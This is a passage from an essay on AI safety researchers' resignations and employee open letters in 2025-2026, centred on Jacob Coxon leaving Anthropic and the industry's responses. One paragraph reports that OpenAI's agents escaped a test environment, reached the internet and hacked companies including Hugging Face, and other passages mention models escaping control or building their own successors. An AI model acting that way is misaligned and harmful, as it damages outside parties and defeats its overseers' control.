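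These exits did not lead to a rush of others. Fortune reported in January 2025 that Steven Adler had left OpenAI and described the race to build human-level AI as a risky gamble. Most of his colleagues stayed. Coxon took note when Kokotajlo and other safety staff left OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, but he stayed at OpenAI for about two more years and then joined Anthropic. If their departures contributed to his decision to quit Anthropic, they did so slowly, and he gives a different reason for quitting.

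### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model first learns from vast amounts of data. A former colleague at OpenAI remembered him as a "normal researcher" who worried about AI no more than most. A friend had once urged him to stop because the work could be dangerous, but he had continued.

He told New York Magazine that he decided to leave after talking with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the next year. He had assumed that society would take superintelligence seriously as it approached. Instead he found that some of the people involved no longer expected governments to regulate AI in time, let alone cooperate internationally.

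On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translates his posts at length, includes his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in public to seem reasonable but admit their fears in private. He also wrote that no private company should decide to start the final race towards superintelligence, and that he was optimistic about agreements to slow down.

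Coxon then asked researchers at other companies whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "call for different conditions". Nolan took this as an appeal to follow Coxon, who had resigned, but researchers could also stay and call for different conditions.

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, and employees had to stay six before they received any shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) is otherwise critical, but Forlini thought that giving up the shares made Coxon more credible, because nobody could accuse him of profiting from the company's coming stock market listing. Experiments on costly actions suggest that many people would agree.

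But he still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford in November, he called them "blood money" and explained why he had kept them: "I like money, bro". People mocked him online, and a few days later he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). That promise is weaker evidence of conviction than leaving Anthropic when he did, because he made it only after the mockery.

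### Agreement and criticism

Several people who knew the companies from inside quickly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg treats Benton as a current employee, but Hindustan Times reports that he had left in late August for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Alex Turner said he had left Google DeepMind in June over similar concerns (Williamson, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*).

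Hubinger's agreement with Coxon's claim probably did more than the resignation to make outsiders take it seriously. A single employee may leave because of a grievance or an unusual opinion, but Hubinger still worked at the company, ran its research on the problem Coxon described, and had no obvious reason to make his employer look unprepared.

Politicians of both American parties responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". According to the Associated Press, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and told his followers that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of models that might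 escape control. President Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the United States needed.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (NDTV, *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work. Anthropic committed to only the first of Amodei's three steps, letting outside evaluators into the company with the same access as employees (AFP, *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree*, 2026). Amodei also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting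 model training or technical progress" (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*).

Many people criticised Coxon for being vague. Forlini complained that Coxon had named no project to stop and no executive who had ignored a warning. Ian Krietzberg, a reporter who covers AI, said Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Coxon largely agrees. He rejects the label "whistleblower" and says he only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private. He also told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety. His resignation is therefore poor evidence of any specific wrongdoing at Anthropic, but it could correct outsiders who had taken the researchers' public silence as a sign of confidence.

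Others saw the resignation as part of a coordinated campaign for rules that would suit the largest companies. According to Hindustan Times, Coxon decided to leave on his own, then sought advice from friends and people who work on AI safety, who quickly spread his message. Some of their organisations had funders with links to effective altruism. So the critics are right that an organised network promoted the resignation, but nothing in this account suggests that the network arranged it. Amodei's support for regulation is weak evidence of coordination, since he had called for a way to slow down before Coxon left.

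Some people turned against the companies without believing the warning. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that AI agents based on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he thinks the public should be angry at companies whose leaders believe they might be building something that will destroy the world. So a resignation could damage a company's legitimacy even among people who think the leaver's fears are exaggerated, because they may condemn the company for being willing to take what it believes is a deadly risk.

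### His example or his timing

Coxon may simply have spoken when people were ready to listen. Lichtenberg points out that opinion had already turned against the data centres that AI companies depend on. Three sets of polling and tracking data show opinion shifting in February and March 2026 from a roughly even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building data centres rapidly, and 77 percent worried about their electricity bills. Republican and Democratic governors who had welcomed the industry were restricting it.

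This helps to explain why politicians of both parties saw little risk in agreeing with him. It is a less convincing explanation for the size of his audience, since Sharma resigned just as opinion on data centres was turning and drew about a hundredth as many views. Concern about electricity prices is also very different from fear of extinction, though people who already resented the companies may have been more willing to believe they were reckless.

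The summer's security failures were more relevant to Coxon's warning. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Altman described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Leike and Sharma had warned about systems that might one day act against their makers' wishes, and by the time Coxon resigned, OpenAI had disclosed an actual case.

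Two other departures suggest that timing was not enough either. Turner left Google DeepMind in June and Benton left Anthropic in late August, both with fears much like Coxon's, but most people heard about their fears only after Coxon's post. The comparison is imperfect because neither man seems to have given such a stark public warning when he left, but it does suggest that a quiet resignation changes few minds, even when the public is receptive.

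Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A post can spread widely because a few large accounts happen to share it early, while an equally good one goes unnoticed. If that happened here, Coxon's large audience is no evidence that he was more right than Sharma, and people may have overestimated how many others agreed with him.

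The company leaders had mostly changed their position before Coxon resigned. In June, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. In July, Hassabis proposed an industry body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown, and later that month Altman said that developers might have to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a post in favour of slowing down two days before Coxon's. In his essay, Amodei gave two other reasons for his new caution: AI's growing ability to improve itself and the Hugging Face attack. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* likewise attributes the leaders' agreement partly to new evidence from such incidents, though it calls Coxon's resignation the latest trigger.

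Coxon probably influenced the timing of the leaders' statements more than their beliefs. With the public and politicians suddenly paying attention, Amodei had a good reason to publish that week, and his rivals would have found it awkward to disagree. Coxon's effect on public attention is much clearer. Forlini heard about him from a group chat of reporters who don't cover technology, which had never happened to her with an AI story.

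### Since September

Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied its new models, and he agreed with others who had recently left that the companies were not being careful enough (Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*). He mainly complained that staff rushed from one launch to the next and assumed they could fix any problem after it appeared. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Days before he resigned, OpenAI had dismissed three researchers over leaks of sensitive information, according to Arab48.

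Robinson agreed with earlier leavers and may have been influenced by them, but he also had three and a half years of his own experience to go on. One more prominent resignation does not amount to a cascade, though anyone at Anthropic who was thinking of following Coxon also had a strong financial reason to wait, since the company was about to sell shares to the public.

The sale in November raised about $81 billion, the most of any stock market listing in history, and the company was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. The publicity clearly did not deter investors, though they may have believed the warnings and still expected to make money.

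Hiring would be a better test of whether Coxon changed what researchers consider acceptable. The companies could compare applications and accepted offers before and after 8 September, separately for capabilities and safety jobs. The figures would still be hard to interpret, because Anthropic's listing made its jobs more attractive to some people in the same months. Most coverage of the aftermath has been about politicians and executives rather than hiring.

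OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work. In October OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model after its researchers raised safety concerns, and paused training of its most advanced models. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next flagship model at least six weeks late, though smaller research projects continued. Dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were making similar moves (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)). If protest contributed to the delay, it reduced capabilities work without further resignations, but Amodei attributed the delay to stricter safety requirements for the next generation of models.

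No binding agreement has followed. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but by early December there were no new laws and no real enforcement (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026)). ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) had warned soon after Amodei's essay that acting on the agreement would be harder than announcing it. Amodei now argues that only a law can make every company comply. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, dismissed his proposals as regulatory capture, meaning rules that only large companies can afford.

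### Google and Project Maven

Employees who stay can also protest. The best-known success came in 2018, after Google staff learned that the company was helping the US Defense Department use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. About 4,000 of them eventually signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen people resigned.

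In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and days later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Employees had changed what Google did within about two months of publishing their letter. It helped that the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, that researchers with the right skills were scarce, and that the signers wanted one specific thing that Google could do alone. Hardly any signers worked on the project, so few had to give up their own work.

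The Defense Department found other contractors, and Maven continued. By 2026 Maven was using a model from Anthropic, according to *Also, a new open letter advocating for pro-human values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Google took on other military work, and in February 2025 it removed from its principles the promise not to build AI for weapons. Staff had won a policy change in 2018, but management still had the power to reverse it. Google's workforce had also changed a great deal by 2025, and a norm can fade when the people who established it leave.

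The protest probably did more than private refusals could have. Each engineer who disliked the contract learned that thousands of colleagues did too. Google's managers could also see that they risked losing staff they needed for far more profitable work. But a promise not to build weapons doesn't affect most of an AI company's business, so the case is weak evidence of how managers would respond if thousands of employees objected to capabilities work itself.

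### From 13 signatures to 1,324

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees, with Kokotajlo among the organisers, published a letter asking AI companies for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They wanted companies to stop forbidding criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

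Only 13 people signed the letter, and six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Readers could learn from the list that some insiders were worried and afraid to say so under their own names. The list may have been less useful to a nervous employee looking for colleagues who shared her concerns, because she couldn't tell which of them had signed.

Two years later, on 28 July 2026, far more employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August. About 86 percent of the people in the later total had signed by the first day's count. Employees had shared the letter privately before it was published, so most signatories did not join after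 seeing a long public list of names, though they may have known that colleagues were signing.

The signers warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They said that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the means to slow everyone down together. So they asked the US government for help. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* include Leike, several of Anthropic's other co-founders and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division.

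Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague, which helped it attract support. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, praised the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* for asking only that people prepare to slow down. Someone could sign it without believing that it was already time to slow down, or that AI might kill everyone. Yet Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported it as a call to slow down now. Readers of the headline would have thought the signers were demanding more than they had agreed to.

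Some signers went further in comments beneath the letter. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote of a "deadly race" that nobody was willing to leave unilaterally. Such comments are better evidence of what employees think than the number of signatures, because their writers chose the words themselves.

The difference between the two letters suggests that expressing worry in public had become much more acceptable inside the companies, but the comparison is imperfect because the letters made different requests. In 2024 the signers asked their employers to give up control over what staff could say. In 2026 they asked a government for help with something several of their employers already supported, and signing took very little courage for employees whose chief executive had also signed. Metz and Ghaffary report that Anthropic publicly backed the letter the day it came out, and OpenAI told CNN that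 it agreed with the aim.

### The Pentagon dispute

Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" that backed their rival Anthropic against the Defense Department, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its AI in weapons that could choose and kill targets without human involvement, and the department was reportedly negotiating with Google and OpenAI to replace it.

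They wrote that officials were trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They wanted the letter to create a shared understanding. Kuran's account of hidden opinions suggests why this might work, since people who would refuse only if others did must first know that others would.

The Defense Department cancelled Anthropic's contract anyway and reached an agreement with OpenAI. Knowing where colleagues stood did not give employees control over what their company signed, though it may have influenced how they felt about working there. Anthropic's reputation benefited because hundreds of people at competing companies had sided with it. Dissent at one AI company can make another look more respectable, as Leike's resignation also did.

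### Whether dissent from inside protects the companies

Hubinger's warning makes it hard to argue that AI must be safe because sensible people build it, since he is a sensible person who builds it while fearing that it could kill everyone. Sanders, like von der Leyen, cited the builders as witnesses to the danger. Dissent clearly weakens the endorsement signal about whether the work is safe.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, observes that Coxon and Hubinger both knew the argument that a less careful rival would take the lead if their company stopped. Coxon decided that it no longer justified his work, while Hubinger still thought it did and admitted how bad the situation was. A student may find Hubinger's example more comfortable, because it allows her to be honest about the danger and keep the job. She could find much the same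 compromise in Carlsmith's essay, but Hubinger spoke to a far larger audience and after years inside the company.

More than 1,300 signatures may have strengthened that impression, because they showed that worried people commonly work at AI companies, which is a descriptive norm, and none of the signers promised to quit. *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a LessWrong post, appeals to staff to quit and also suggests that they strike until their employers replace capabilities research with alignment research. A commenter replied that strikers would just lose their jobs, though a strike might accomplish something in a year or two. A strike would make it much harder to treat the strikers' continued employment as consent.

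Managers can also listen to criticism without acting on it. Kokotajlo told New York Magazine that OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening to people and saying they agreed, but then did nothing. Coxon recalled that at Anthropic someone could politely tell colleagues that they were about to destroy the world, and then everyone would end the video call. Both men had left in protest, so they may remember the worst. Anthropic's later decision to delay a model and move engineers to safety work suggests that its leaders do sometimes act, whatever persuaded them. But if Coxon's account is fair, tolerance of dissent can make employees feel that they are doing something about the danger when they are only discussing it.

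Companies also know that recruits' choices influence others. Amodei wrote in November that when candidates joined because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He said that after a few did, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the effect but worried that candidates might mention safety because they thought Anthropic wanted to hear it, which would mislead its rivals about recruits' priorities.

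This is a chief executive's own description of how the endorsement signal works, and it gives some support to the claim that joining a careful company can improve the others. But the signal works only if the candidate joins Anthropic and praises it to competitors. If the practice is good but the company is still doing something reckless, the recruit both spreads a useful norm and makes a reckless company look better.

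Anthropic invited dozens of religious scholars to confidential meetings about the moral character of its models. Luke Burgis, a Catholic writer, declined because he suspected that the company wanted people like him to lend moral credibility to a course it had already chosen. Several who attended told the New York Times that they left without knowing how their advice would affect the company's decisions.

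An employee who wants to stay without lending that sort of credibility could say publicly what would make her leave. In November Coxon said that Anthropic should refuse to let its models build their own successors without human direction, and allowing this could be one such condition. If several hundred employees promised to resign once their company allowed it, outsiders could no longer assume that they would go along with whatever the company did next. It would also be easy to check whether they kept the promise, since everyone would know who had signed it and who still worked there.
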